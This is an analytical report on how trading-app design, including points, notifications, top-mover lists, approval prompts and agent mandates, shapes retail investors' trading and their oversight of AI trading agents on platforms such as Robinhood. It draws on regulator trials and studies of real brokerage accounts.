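# How interface design shapes retail users' oversight of AI financial agents

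## Trading agents in retail apps and what it means to oversee one

A trading agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that can choose and place orders in someone's brokerage account. Professional firms have traded by computer for decades, but in 2026 several brokers opened their systems to agents that act for retail investors, individuals who invest their own money. Users instruct these agents in ordinary sentences. Depending on the settings, an agent asks its user before each order or places orders without asking.

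Someone who uses an agent hands over part of the work of trading and takes on the job of supervising it, nearly all of which happens through an app. The user funds the account on one screen, approves or rejects requests, receives notifications of purchases, and can press a button to cut the agent off. Designers of trading apps have long used digital engagement practices, which are features that steer behaviour, such as points, notifications, leaderboards or lists of popular stocks. They can also add friction, which is a deliberate step, question or delay before an action takes effect. Once an agent has access to the account, these design choices affect how much control the user has over the trades it proposes.

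Automated investing is older than trading agents, but earlier services settled more of the plan in advance. A robo-adviser asks a few questions, assigns the customer a ready-made mix of funds and rebalances it from time to time. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) contrasts this with telling a trading agent to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The agent has to decide what counts as dramatic, which holdings to sell and how much of each, and then it sells them. Its user often can't read the whole plan beforehand, as a robo-adviser's customer can, because much of it doesn't exist until the agent acts.

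### From a sentence to an order

The largest rollout so far is at Robinhood, a US brokerage app with roughly 29 million customers. Robinhood launched Agentic Trading as a public beta on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). Customers could connect an agent from another company and let it buy and sell stocks.

The agent connects to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services. A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act on its output. The broker runs a server that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs, and the agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model outputs a tool's name and inputs, the software sends the request to the broker's server, which carries it out. The software then passes the result back to the model as text. One instruction can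 set off a long chain of tool calls.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools from the early months, when agents could trade only stocks. With them, an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" would travel roughly like this:

1. The user types the sentence into the agent's chat window, and the agent's software sends it to the model along with the list of tools and the earlier conversation.
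2. The model calls the search tool to turn "Ford" into a ticker symbol.
3. It requests a current price and the account's buying power. Since $200 rarely buys a whole number of shares, it also checks whether Robinhood sells fractions of this one.
4. It can call a review tool, which simulates the order and returns any warnings.
5. The agent shows the user the details and waits, or it skips this step. A request that the user accept or refuse one proposed action before it happens is an approval prompt.
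6. The model calls the tool that places the order. Robinhood sends the order to a trading firm or an exchange, which fills it, and the user's phone shows a notification.

Steps 2 to 4 can vary because the model's output determines which tools run and in what sequence. Robinhood says an agent can use the review tool, but does not say that every order must go through it.

This hardly matters for the Ford order, because the sentence already specifies the stock, the direction and the amount. Other instructions leave far more to the model. In one sample request from Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the user tells the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, but doesn't specify which companies, how many, or how much to invest. A more specific sample is to buy $100 of a certain stock whenever its price falls 2% or more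 in a day. It doesn't specify whether the fall is measured from the previous day's close or that morning's high, or whether the agent should buy again if the price recovers and falls a second time before the market closes. It also sets no limit on buying during a long slide, so the agent could keep buying until the account runs out of money.

The user's mandate is everything the user has told the agent it may do, including goals, instructions in words, settings and limits. Robinhood's software enforces some parts of the mandate. For example, even if the model misreads an instruction, it can place orders only in an agentic account, a separate brokerage account holding the only money the agent may trade. Other parts, such as a chat message saying "keep it fairly cautious", work only as far as the model interprets them the way the user meant. A user who looks back over a mandate may see a single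 list of rules and not notice that the software enforces only some of them.

An outside agent can trade in only one of the user's Robinhood accounts, which confines trading losses to that account. But it can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the user's Robinhood accounts, and this information goes to whichever company supplies the model.

### What is live, and how much people use it

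Connecting an outside agent took some skill. Users had to add a server address to an AI program, sometimes by typing a command into a terminal, and finish the setup on a desktop computer. On 29 September 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version for customers without that skill. The customer names an agent, opens an agentic account and picks a model inside the app. Approval prompts are on by default.

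Reports from that week disagree about when customers could start. Fortune's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) said all of the roughly 29 million customers would have access "starting this week". Robinhood's own announcement described the agents as already in the app, but further down as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". Two days later, the summary of PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) still said customers would get them "soon". Robinhood's "coming soon" wording is the more reliable description of access in the last days of September, and it covers only eligible U.S. customers.

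Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on the 27 October earnings call that agentic trading now worked directly in the app, though the in-app functions were at an early stage, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). By mid-November the comparison site Finder listed the built-in agents as available for stocks, options and cryptocurrency.

A Loop turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent repeats around the clock or on a schedule, for instance checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold. Roberts described Loops among the things the new agents could do, but Robinhood's announcement listed them as "coming soon". *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for the agents, still did so a month later, and Finder listed them as unreleased in mid-November. Going into December 2026,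 eligible US customers can run an agent inside the app and customers with outside agents can keep using those, but on the latest evidence Robinhood has not released Loops. Agents can already trade without a prompt for each order, and Loops would make it easy to keep them trading overnight.

By the September announcement, customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts, up from the 70,000 that The Information reported for early July. Robinhood also stated that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. A tool call may be a price check, a look at the portfolio or a search for a ticker, so this is not a count of trades, although Roberts's article describes agents as "transacting" that often. Thirty million calls across 150,000 accounts is about 200 per account per day, which is plausible for software that polls prices but far too high for trades. Trading volume also supports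 this reading. Finder, citing the company, gives a later count of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion traded in total. That is roughly $15 million per trading day since May, so thirty million trades a day would average about fifty cents each.

The sums at stake are small so far. Tenev put the assets in agentic accounts at over $250 million, or about $1,250 to $1,700 per account, depending on which account count is used. Fewer than 1% of Robinhood customers have opened one. In July The Information found that customers largely used the accounts to experiment. Some used the agent mainly for research, some compared its results with their own, and some had several agents compete. These customers were willing to connect a server by hand, so their habits may be a poor guide to how people who tap through a setup screen would use an agent.

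The volume traded over about half a year is more than six times the money in the accounts. This is not a precise turnover rate, because it counts both purchases and sales, the balances were smaller at the start, and options can inflate such totals. Still, it suggests that a good part of the money is changing hands often. Robinhood designs the controls on the agent and also earns money when the agent trades. It charges no commission on stocks, but The Information notes that most of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from customers' trading, through payments from the firms and exchanges that receive their orders.

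Webull, eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let customers connect outside agents, as Robinhood does. The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to the major AI assistants, and Public and SoFi offer AI trading tools inside their own apps.

### What oversight requires

Robinhood tells customers that they are in charge of their trades, and its terms make them responsible for whatever the agent does. But a person can be fully responsible in this legal sense with very little idea of what is going on. Meaningful oversight is stricter, and a user has it when four conditions all hold: the user knows what the agent may do, sees the information relevant to a decision, can change the outcome in time, and actually catches faults.

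Suppose a user puts $1,000 into an agentic account and tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock after every 2% fall. The first condition fails if she believes the agent will buy once or twice, when the rule allows it to spend the whole $1,000 on one company. The second fails if she sees the correct ticker and price for each order, but the screen doesn't show that this is the sixth purchase in two weeks. The third fails if an accurate notification arrives only after the exchange has filled the order, when she can't prevent that purchase but might still prevent the next one.

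Unlike the first three conditions, the fourth can't be confirmed by inspecting the interface. A user may still accept a faulty order when every fact is on the screen and the refuse button works. Two familiar reasons are approval fatigue, the tendency to accept prompts without reading them after seeing many, and automation complacency, which is reduced checking of a system because it usually works. Testing whether a particular design leaves room for them requires measuring two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of faulty or unauthorised proposals that the user accepts, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of sound proposals that the user accepts. If an agent makes 100 proposals of which 10 are faulty, and the user accepts 4 of the faulty ones and 81 of the other 90, the rates are 40% and 90%. Either rate alone would be misleading. For example, a user who refuses every proposal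 has an unsafe approval rate of zero but gets no use from the agent.

A user can exercise oversight at four points, and the conditions are not equally easy to meet at each.

Before any trading, the user chooses the model, decides how much money to transfer, and writes the mandate. She can also set standing rules that allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or refer it to her for a decision, and brokers offer various limits for this purpose. She has time to think and no market is moving against her, but she doesn't yet know which orders the agent will place. Price may also influence her choices. Robinhood offers one of OpenAI's cheaper models free until the end of 2026 and charges for the stronger ones, which may lead a new user to choose the weaker model before she has seen any of them trade.

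A user can accept or refuse each order if the app offers approval prompts and she has left them on. In the May beta, Robinhood promised order previews "when appropriate", and an agent instructed not to ask could trade without confirmation. Finder reported in November that Robinhood was still rolling out its own approval setting to customers with outside agents. The approval prompt is a user's only chance to stop a specific bad trade before it costs her anything, and she gives up that chance when she lets the agent act alone.

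While the agent runs, she gets a notification for each trade and can watch a live feed of its activity with the running profit or loss. She can cancel unfilled orders or press a button to disconnect the agent. Disconnecting it doesn't undo its past purchases, so how useful her oversight is at this stage depends on how quickly she checks and how quickly the agent trades. Robinhood warns that these strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

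After the agent has traded, the user can review the order history. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what it did, and help with disputes. The user can also sell what the agent should not have bought, at whatever the price is by then, and rewrite the mandate so the agent does not place the same order again.

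## What trading-app design did to trading, herding and losses

Most of what researchers know about trading apps comes from people who placed their own orders rather than using an AI agent. In the first quarter of 2020, Robinhood's customers traded nine times as many shares as E-Trade's customers, and 40 times as many as Charles Schwab's, for each dollar in the average account. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) quotes these figures from press reports and notes that half of Robinhood's users were investing for the first time. So the app may have made people trade more, or it may have attracted people who already wanted to trade a lot.

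Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), in *Digital engagement practices*, describe a 2022 survey of 3,000 trading-app users by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Customers of the apps with more digital engagement practices traded more often and were more likely to show signs of problem gambling. But the survey doesn't settle whether the design caused this behaviour either, because people who like gambling might prefer apps with features such as confetti.

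Researchers have got round this problem in two ways. Some run trials that randomly assign people to different versions of a mock app. Others study real accounts where an arbitrary cutoff or a staggered launch, for example, changed what users saw without changing who they were. The account studies involve real savings rather than the pennies at stake in the trials, but each study's findings are open to some dispute.

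### Points and prizes

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) tested whether people trade more when an app gives them points for it. For its *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in play money and traded six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. The stock prices followed those of small, volatile technology companies in 2021. Participants got about a dollar for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance, which gave them some reason to trade well. The OSC randomly assigned each person to a plain screen, one that gave points for trading or one that listed heavily traded stocks. With about 800 people in each group, random assignment spreads keen and cautious traders roughly evenly, so a clear difference in trading has to come from the screen.

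On the points screen, each purchase or sale earned 100 points, and 1,200 points were worth one cent, so trading every stock every week would have earned less than eight cents. This group made 25.5 trades on average, against 18.4 on the plain screen, though the roughly seven extra trades earned a little over half a cent. After adjusting for age, income and similar differences, OSC estimates that the points increased trading by 39%.

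Hardly anyone would trade seven more times for half a cent, so participants probably treated the points as a score. Perhaps people like watching a number go up and would also trade more for points in a real account. But participants may also have taken the points as a hint about what they were supposed to do in an artificial task. Someone trading with her own savings already has goals and might care less about the score.

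In their trial for the FCA, Gathergood and colleagues recruited 9,140 people in the UK, about half of them users of trading apps. Each participant received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, to spread over nine investments in a market that ran for five minutes. Every trade after the first allocation cost 2% of its value, and prices fluctuated unpredictably around a steady growth rate. The best plan was therefore to invest everything at the start, leave it alone and spend the five minutes on a second task, which paid a penny for each short code copied correctly. People in the control group, whose app had none of the added features, still made 13.6 trades on average. Participants in experiments like this evidently trade readily even when it costs them money, so the differences between groups are more informative than the total number of trades.

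One group started with 1,000 points and had a 70% chance of another 1,000 with each later purchase. More points meant better odds in a £10 prize draw, which was worth about a tenth of a penny to the average participant. This group made 1.6 more trades than the control group, an increase of 12%. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the fees in their trial may explain why the effect is so much smaller than Ontario's 39%. This is plausible, but the two trials also differed in length, in whether selling earned points and in whether the points were guaranteed. Both trials support the claim that token rewards cause extra trading, but a broker could not apply either percentage to its own customers.

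Decoration without prizes seems to have a smaller effect. In an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, summarised by Gathergood and colleagues, trading volume was 5% higher with badges and congratulatory messages. The increase was 12.5% among participants who said they preferred such designs, and this group generally knew less about finance. In a laboratory study for the French regulator, Broihanne found that confetti and encouraging messages made no difference to how much risk people took.

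All these participants placed their own trades, so a reward could only work by getting them to tap more often. A user with a trading agent could earn the same reward by giving the agent a looser mandate.

### Notifications and flashing prices

A second group in the FCA trial received notifications such as "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!" A new one appeared every 15 seconds and stayed on screen for ten, even while participants were copying out codes. The notifications were uninformative because past price moves in this market did not predict future ones. People who received them made on average 1.5 (11%) more trades than the control group.

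Notifications and the prize draw also led participants to trade riskier investments. In the control group, 36% of trades were in the riskiest investments. Notifications raised this share by 3.5 percentage points, which is not very surprising, since the messages mentioned only medium-risk and high-risk investments. The prize draw raised it by 2 points, even though it didn't steer anyone towards a particular investment. At the end, about 30% of a control-group portfolio was in high-risk investments, and none of the features left people with significantly riskier holdings than that, probably because participants both bought and sold more of the risky investments.

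A third group saw prices flicker red and green as they changed. These participants did not trade significantly more than the control group, but they opened the panel showing an investment's past performance and risk score 10% less often. All the features in the trial, including flashing prices, drew people away from the paid copying task, and they completed 8% to 25% fewer codes. A designer who checked only whether a feature increased trading would have considered flashing prices harmless. But they might be worse than notifications for someone supervising an agent, because a supervisor needs to look at the kind of information these participants checked less often.

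Studies of real accounts found similar effects from notifications. According to the FCA team's review, Moss found in 2022 that notifications about price moves of 5% up or down increased retail trading on Robinhood by 25% just after they arrived. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam found in a large broker's records that notifications led customers to trade with more leverage, which means a larger position for the same money and so larger gains and losses. OSC puts the difference at 19 percentage points.

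In such records, the effect of a notification is hard to separate from the effect of the price jump that triggered it. A jump also gets a stock into the news, so some customers would have traded anyway. A fixed threshold such as 5% helps, since a researcher can compare stocks that just crossed it with stocks that just missed it. The FCA trial avoids the problem because it assigned messages at random. The trials and the records from real accounts agree, which is good reason to think that price notifications cause trading.

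Part of the reason may be that a message suggests a pattern. Chapkovski and co-authors notified their participants whenever a price had risen or fallen three times in a row, in a market where such runs did not predict later prices. Some participants rightly ignored the messages, but others sold after a run of rises and bought after a run of falls, apparently expecting the price to reverse.

An agent's notifications to its user report a purchase that has already happened, and they could as easily prompt a useful check as a needless trade, so none of this applies to them directly.

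The effects differed by sex, age and financial literacy. In the FCA trial, notifications and the prize draw raised women's trading by more than men's. Flashing prices and a leaderboard had a larger effect on people with low financial literacy, who traded significantly more with the leaderboard. Among participants under 35, every feature except flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio than in the control group, although there was no such effect on average across all ages. Gathergood and colleagues corrected only their main tests for the number of comparisons, so some of these subgroup results may be due to chance. Arnold and co-authors found the strongest reaction to notifications among young, inexperienced men, which is consistent with the FCA result on age but less consistent with the one on women. They measured leverage, whereas the FCA trial measured the number of trades, and neither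 study is a sound basis for a broker to profile susceptible customers.

### Lists, feeds and other people's trades

Points and notifications affected how much people traded, while lists mostly affected which stocks they chose. The remaining group in Ontario's 2022 trial saw three stocks each week labelled as the most actively traded. They traded about as often as participants with the plain screen, but the listed stocks made up 50% of the value they traded, compared with 44% in the control group. The OSC reports this difference of about six percentage points as a relative increase, describing people as 14% more likely to trade the listed stocks. The list did not make portfolios measurably less diversified, though with only six stocks on offer, diversification had little room to fall.

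A list of this kind draws people's attention to a few stocks and suggests that other investors have good reasons for buying them. *Gamification Revisited*, a follow-up that OSC published in 2024, examined the influence of other investors. In the same sort of simulated market, 3,509 Canadians traded while the researchers promoted certain stocks through three channels. One group saw a social feed with invented posts from other users. Another saw a table of how many users had bought and sold each stock. A third saw the exact trades of a "high performing" user, in dollars, and could copy them. Anyone who followed the promotions correctly made money for the first two weeks, after which gains and losses alternated.

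The promoted stocks' share of trading was, in relative terms, 12% higher with the feed than in the control group and 18% higher with the trader to copy. The table of purchases and sales had no effect. OSC attributes these differences to mental effort. Copying an exact trade takes almost none, a post needs a little interpretation, and a table of counts leaves the reader to work out what to do. This explanation fits the order of the results, but OSC proposed it after seeing them, and the channels also differ in other ways. For example, the trader to copy had a profile and a reputation for success, which the table lacked.

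If effort does matter, it matters a good deal for trading agents, because a user can accept an agent's proposed order with a tap. The order also names the stock, direction and amount. OSC's participants had to type each copied trade by hand, so the researchers think their result understates the effect of real copy trading.

Leaderboards rank users by their returns. In OSC's experiment, users shown one made about 2.5 fewer trades than the control group, a fall of 14%, although OSC had predicted that competition would make people trade more. People near the top and bottom of the ranking traded less than those in the middle. Leaders may have been protecting their position and those at the bottom giving up, but OSC didn't test that. In the FCA trial, a leaderboard didn't change the number of trades but raised the number of shares bought by 6%. A regulator that wanted to ban a feature for increasing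 trading frequency would have a much stronger case against points than against leaderboards.

Barber and colleagues looked for the effect of lists in real accounts. Until August 2020, Robinhood published how many of its users held each stock, and the website Robintrack saved the counts, usually hourly. On an average day between May 2018 and August 2020, ten stocks accounted for 35% of net buying by Robinhood users, compared with 24% among US retail investors in general. Economists call it herding when many investors buy the same thing at the same time. Barber and colleagues explain it through attention. Investors can buy any of several thousand stocks but can usually sell only those they own, so what they notice influences their buying more than their selling.

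Again, the clustering could come from the customers rather than the app. To test this, Barber and colleagues first used a series of outages. On 2 March 2020, Robinhood's system was down for nearly the whole trading day. Retail investors' share of all trades fell by less than one percentage point across the market, but by about five points in the 50 stocks with the strongest signs of investor attention. This is good evidence that Robinhood users favored such stocks more than other retail investors did. It doesn't show that the app made them do so, because an outage removes both the users and the app.

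The better evidence comes from Top Movers, a list of the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most since the previous day's close. Robinhood showed rising and falling stocks together, whereas most financial websites separate them and often display the winners more prominently. If Robinhood users were buying from the list, they should have bought big losers about as eagerly as big winners. They did, while other retail investors strongly preferred the winners.

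To rule out the possibility that Robinhood had simply attracted more bargain hunters, Barber and colleagues used the company's rule that a stock could appear on the Top Movers list only if the firm was worth more than $300 million. A bargain hunter has no reason to prefer a firm worth $310 million to one worth $290 million, but only the larger firm could appear on the list. Among stocks with similar price jumps, those just above the cutoff gained roughly 100 more Robinhood holders during the day than those just below it. The estimates range from about 50 to 250, depending on how wide a band of firms they compared and what curve they fitted. When they repeated the test at $250 million, where nothing about the list changes, they found no such difference.

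This method, called a regression discontinuity, comes close to a randomised trial for firms near the cutoff, and it shows that the list itself caused people to buy. A trading agent can search thousands of stocks and might not need such a shortcut, but its user can still take an idea from the list and put it into the mandate. Agents built on the same model could also herd for other reasons.

### Trading from a phone

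Robinhood's app also made placing an order very easy, which one would expect to make trading more impulsive. The effect of ease is harder to test than the effect of a list because ease is spread over the whole product. Kalda, Loos and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Smart(Phone) Investing?* using data from two German banks that introduced trading apps while customers could still trade by computer and other means. More than 18,000 customers used the apps between 2010 and 2017, and the banks recorded the device used for each trade.

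This let the researchers compare purchases that the same person made in the same month on different devices, which removes the effect of all lasting differences between people and of slower changes such as a growing appetite for risk. Investors were more likely to buy lottery-type assets on their phones. These assets are cheap and volatile and occasionally produce very large gains. The increase equaled 67% of the average rate among smartphone users. Using a phone also raised the chance that a purchase was one of the past year's best performers by 8.7 percentage points, and the chance that it was one of the worst by 6.6 points.

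Kalda and colleagues tested whether customers were only moving their risky trades to the phone, which would have left their savings as a whole no riskier than before. They studied one of the banks, which had released its app for iPhones and Android phones at different times. If customers were only moving trades, their purchases on other devices should have become less risky once the app came out, but these purchases became, if anything, riskier as well.

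It was hard to establish what about the phone caused the effect. The effect was stronger after the exchanges had closed, but it remained when the researchers compared trades made at the same time of day. It also remained when they left out the day's big winners and losers, which trading apps tend to display, and when they looked only at mutual funds, which the apps did not feature in this way. Small screens did not explain it, since the effect was no stronger on iPhones than on iPads. Novelty did not explain it either, since the effect was still there up to seven years after a customer first used the app. Kalda and colleagues favour the idea that phones encourage fast, intuitive decisions over slow, deliberate ones. That would fit the stronger effect after the exchanges closed, but they did not directly measure how customers were thinking.

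Their causal claim therefore covers the phone app as a whole, so a designer can't tell from it which part to change. The customers who took up the apps were 45 years old on average and had invested with their bank for nine years. Less experienced investors showed larger effects, so the results could well be worse for younger customers like Robinhood's. It is hard to say how far any of this applies to agents. An agent removes even more of the effort of trading, but it also removes the moment at which these investors acted on impulse, unless they instruct the agent on impulse.

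### What happened to returns

Regulators worry about extra trading largely because Barber and Odean, using records from a US discount broker, reported in 2000 that individual investors who traded the most earned less than those who traded less. The frequent traders paid more in fees, and later work adds that trading often gives people more chances to make common mistakes, such as selling winning stocks too early and holding on to losing ones.

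This comparison is between different people, and frequent traders may be more overconfident to begin with. Barber and Odean later found that investors who switched from telephone to online trading then traded more and earned less. But Kalda and colleagues point out that in such studies, people may adopt a new technology because they already want to trade differently. Apps like Robinhood have also largely dropped commissions since then, and Gathergood and colleagues consider it an open question how much frequent trading costs when each trade is cheap. For these reasons, nobody can use the old gap in returns to convert the 12% increase in trades from the FCA's prize draw into a loss in pounds.

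The trials found no losses. In Ontario in 2022, the groups' average final balances ranged from $12,395 to $12,516, with no significant difference, but trading was free there and the OSC had not expected a difference. In the FCA trial, each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, so the 1.5 extra trades that notifications caused would cost a participant around 0.15 points. Because prices moved at random, individual returns had a standard deviation of almost 29 points. With roughly 1,800 people per group, a difference between two groups would have had to reach about two points to be distinguishable from chance. The trial was therefore very unlikely to detect a loss of the size its fees implied.

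The German banks' records come closer to measuring real losses. After purchase, the assets that investors had bought on their phones had lower Sharpe ratios than their other purchases. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return fluctuates. The phone purchases fluctuated more and also earned less relative to the market. Because the comparison is between trades by the same people, it is decent evidence that trading by phone led them to worse investments. It doesn't show how much worse their whole portfolios did as a result.

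Barber and colleagues measured how stocks performed after Robinhood users rushed into them. For each day, they took the stocks that had at least 100 Robinhood holders and a growing number of holders, then selected the top 0.5% by percentage growth in holders. This gave 4,884 episodes. The stocks rose by an average of 14% on the day of the rush, then trailed the market by an average of 4.7% over the next 20 trading days. The shortfall was larger after bigger rushes, averaging almost 20% in the 45 cases where the number of holders had grown by at least 750% in a day.

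Users can still profit overall from such an episode if enough of them bought before the price rose. Barber and colleagues therefore compared the average prices at which Robinhood users bought and sold from ten days before each rush to 20 days after it, valuing any unsold shares at the last day's price. Users as a group lost about 5.5% relative to an S&P 500 fund. Other traders seem to have expected the drop, because short selling, a bet that a price will fall, was far heavier in these stocks than in others with similar gains.

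The evidence suggests that the rushes themselves caused the fall by pushing prices too high. Stocks that jump by 14% often drop back regardless of who has been buying them, but Barber and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a loss of about 2.6% over five days. They also found losses after rushes into stocks whose price had fallen overnight, which had no overnight gain to reverse. The pattern appeared only in firms worth less than $1 billion, whose prices a crowd of small buyers can move. This evidence is correlational, since the rushes were not randomly assigned.

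The evidence that the app's design caused these losses is weaker still. At the $300 million line, the Top Movers list brought in roughly 100 extra holders, whereas the average rush added about 1,100. These figures suggest that a place on the list could contribute to a rush but would seldom create one by itself, and online forums and the news were drawing people to the same stocks. The test at the line also measured only buying, and did not compare what happened afterwards to the stocks on either side. The list caused purchases, and heavy purchasing came before losses, but these results don't establish how much of the loss the list caused.

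There is also evidence that Robinhood's users did quite well overall. In *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, Welch (2022) built a portfolio that gave more weight to stocks held by more Robinhood accounts. From mid-2018 to mid-2020, this portfolio had good alpha, meaning that it earned more than standard models predict for the risks it took. Users also timed the market well, buying more during the crash of March 2020 and profiting from the recovery.

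These findings conflict less than they seem to, because users can lose 5% on a small, fashionable stock and still earn a respectable return on everything else. Welch's crowd mostly held big companies with heavily traded shares, and Barber and colleagues found no losses after rushes into big companies. They also calculated the performance of Robinhood users as a whole and could not reliably distinguish it from zero, which is worse than Welch's figure but not a sign of heavy losses.

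The data behind the combined portfolio also don't show anyone's individual portfolio or how much money each person had in a stock, as the UCLA Anderson Review notes in its summary of Welch's work. A user with $20 in Apple and $5,000 in a cannabis company counts as one holder of each. If the people who lost heavily were those who put most of their money into one fashionable stock, their losses would barely show in the combined portfolio. Comparing that portfolio with the market also doesn't show what the same users would have earned with a plainer app, so they may have beaten the market and still done worse than they would have without the Top Movers list.

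Answering that would take a trial in real accounts, with the list hidden from a random group of customers and everyone's returns tracked for a year or more. Brokers could run one, since companies routinely test app features on some users before releasing them to the rest. The OSC urged regulators in both of its reports to collect this kind of data from the firms, and in 2026 it tested safeguards on investors.

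## What happens to scrutiny when people delegate

There are two opposite predictions about how the influence of the app's design changes when an agent places the orders instead of the user.

One is that delegation removes the impulses that app design exploits. Points and notifications worked by prompting users to tap, and the German bank customers bought more lottery-type assets when they traded on their phones. A user who writes a sensible mandate in a calm moment and then leaves it alone gives such features far fewer chances to influence their trading.

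Delegation may also shift the interface's influence to the setup, where one careless choice can lead to many trades. Someone who buys $50 of a stock because it appeared on a list of top movers has made one impulsive purchase. If she instead tells an agent to buy $50 of the previous day's biggest gainer every trading day, the agent will make about 250 purchases in a year, though the list had to catch her attention only once.

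No published field study appears to have measured what users of broker-hosted agents look at, how long they spend on each approval prompt or how many faulty orders they stop. These data would best show how delegation affects scrutiny, and brokers could collect most of them. The closest available evidence is the July report by The Information, in which a Robinhood executive described what customers were using their agents for, but not how closely they watched them. For now, any answer has to rely on analogies with older forms of delegation.

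### Copying another trader

On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, a user sets aside some money to follow another investor. The platform then copies that investor's trades in proportion, as they happen, until the user stops it. The user makes one decision at the start and need not make another, as with an agent that trades without prompts.

Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, tested how this affects risk-taking among 176 students in Heidelberg. Each student picked one of four invented assets and decided when to sell it within 40 periods. The safest asset never changed in price. The riskiest normally rose by 10% or fell by 3% each period, but it also had a 4% chance per period of crashing permanently to half its starting price. This gave it about an 80% chance of crashing within 40 periods. Judging by the students' earlier choices between lotteries, only three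 of the 176 should have wanted the riskiest asset.

The students then chose again. A baseline group of 80 repeated the task. Another 48 first saw the baseline group's earlier results, ranked by profit. A further 48 saw the same ranking with a "Copy" button beside each entry, which would give them whatever that person had earned in the second round. In the baseline group, 32% chose the riskiest asset, compared with 48% of those who saw only the ranking. Of those who also had the button, 65% either chose the asset or copied someone who had chosen it before. The ranking alone accounts for about half of the increase. The button accounts for the rest, a difference of eight students out of 48 that could be due to chance.

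The copy button had a clearer effect on how much people read. The ranking opened with the five highest earners, and students had to click to see more. Of the students with a copy button, 29% stopped at the top five and so never saw how badly the riskiest asset had turned out for others. Only 4% of those without the button stopped there. Some had probably already decided to copy and saw no reason to read on. Even so, the group that could delegate looked at less of the information available to both groups.

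Twelve of the 17 students who copied someone picked the top earner. In the second round, that person switched to a less risky asset and did well, so the group with the button had the highest average earnings. The copiers couldn't see that person's next decision when they handed over their money, and it probably wasn't the one they expected, so their good results don't show whether copying was a good idea.

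The copiers also had no way to watch or stop the person they copied, so the experiment tested how people choose a delegate, not how they supervise one. It supports the pessimistic prediction only for setup.

### Robo-advisers

The best evidence for the optimistic prediction comes from robo-advisers in real accounts. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool that an Indian broker introduced in July 2015. It loaded a client's shares, used three years of prices to calculate the mix with the best expected return for its risk, and listed the trades needed to reach that mix. The client could then place all of them with one click.

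Clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number. Their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. The tool also weakened the common bias towards selling winners and keeping losers. Before using it, clients were about two percentage points more likely to sell a winner than a loser, and this gap shrank by about 30% afterwards. Some of this improvement may simply reflect the tool's own trades, which did not follow the bias.

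Clients decided when to use the tool, so they might have been about to change their habits anyway. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the broker's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who missed a call on the same day. Clients' biases still fell in this comparison, but volatility no longer did. This comparison is also imperfect, because the clients who missed the call must include some who would have declined the tool.

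Much of the benefit may have come from the single click. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that clients of a human adviser often get stuck because they have doubts about each stock and each trade, whereas the tool let investors accept the whole plan at once. If so, these investors gained partly because they examined individual trades less. That was reasonable when a fixed formula produced the trades, but it is less reassuring with an agent built on a language model, whose next order may depend on how it interprets a news story.

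The default also mattered a great deal. The tool aimed for the best return relative to risk unless the client specified a level of risk or return, which clients did in fewer than 5% of cases. D'Acunto and colleagues think the tool probably gave too much weight to stocks that had risen strongly in the previous few years. Clients who clicked got that tilt along with the diversification. So the Indian evidence supports both predictions, since the tool reduced the clients' own mistakes and left the goal almost entirely to whoever set the default.

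A robo-adviser in French employee savings plans kept the investor more involved. It proposed a mix of funds at the start and emailed the investor whenever the portfolio drifted too far from that target, but the investor decided whether to act. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) compared subscribers with employees who started to sign up but dropped out. Subscribers made about 0.3 more visits a month to the plan's website, compared with an average of one, and the increase lasted beyond the month they subscribed. The alerts led them to rebalance, and their returns after fees rose by about 2.6% a year, partly because they held more shares.

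Bianchi and Brière also calculated what subscribers would have earned if the robot had rebalanced without asking. The difference averaged about 0.025% a year, so keeping the final say cost these investors almost nothing. Only about 2% of the employees offered the service had subscribed, so subscribers may be unusually attentive or unusually willing to follow advice. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager whose records the study used.

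Delegation therefore doesn't have to make people look at their accounts less. Indian clients also logged in on about one more day per month after using the tool, up from ten days. But both systems left some of the work to the investor, and neither study tested whether those who logged in would have noticed a bad recommendation. The French robot also sent only occasional alerts about a small menu of funds, so asking the investor may be more of a burden with an agent that proposes several trades a day.

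### Choosing an algorithm and following its advice

The evidence is mixed on whether people distrust algorithms in finance, which would make them supervise more carefully. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults chose whether to tie their pay to a human fund manager or an algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two. They were also no quicker to lose confidence in the algorithm than in the human after a mistake.

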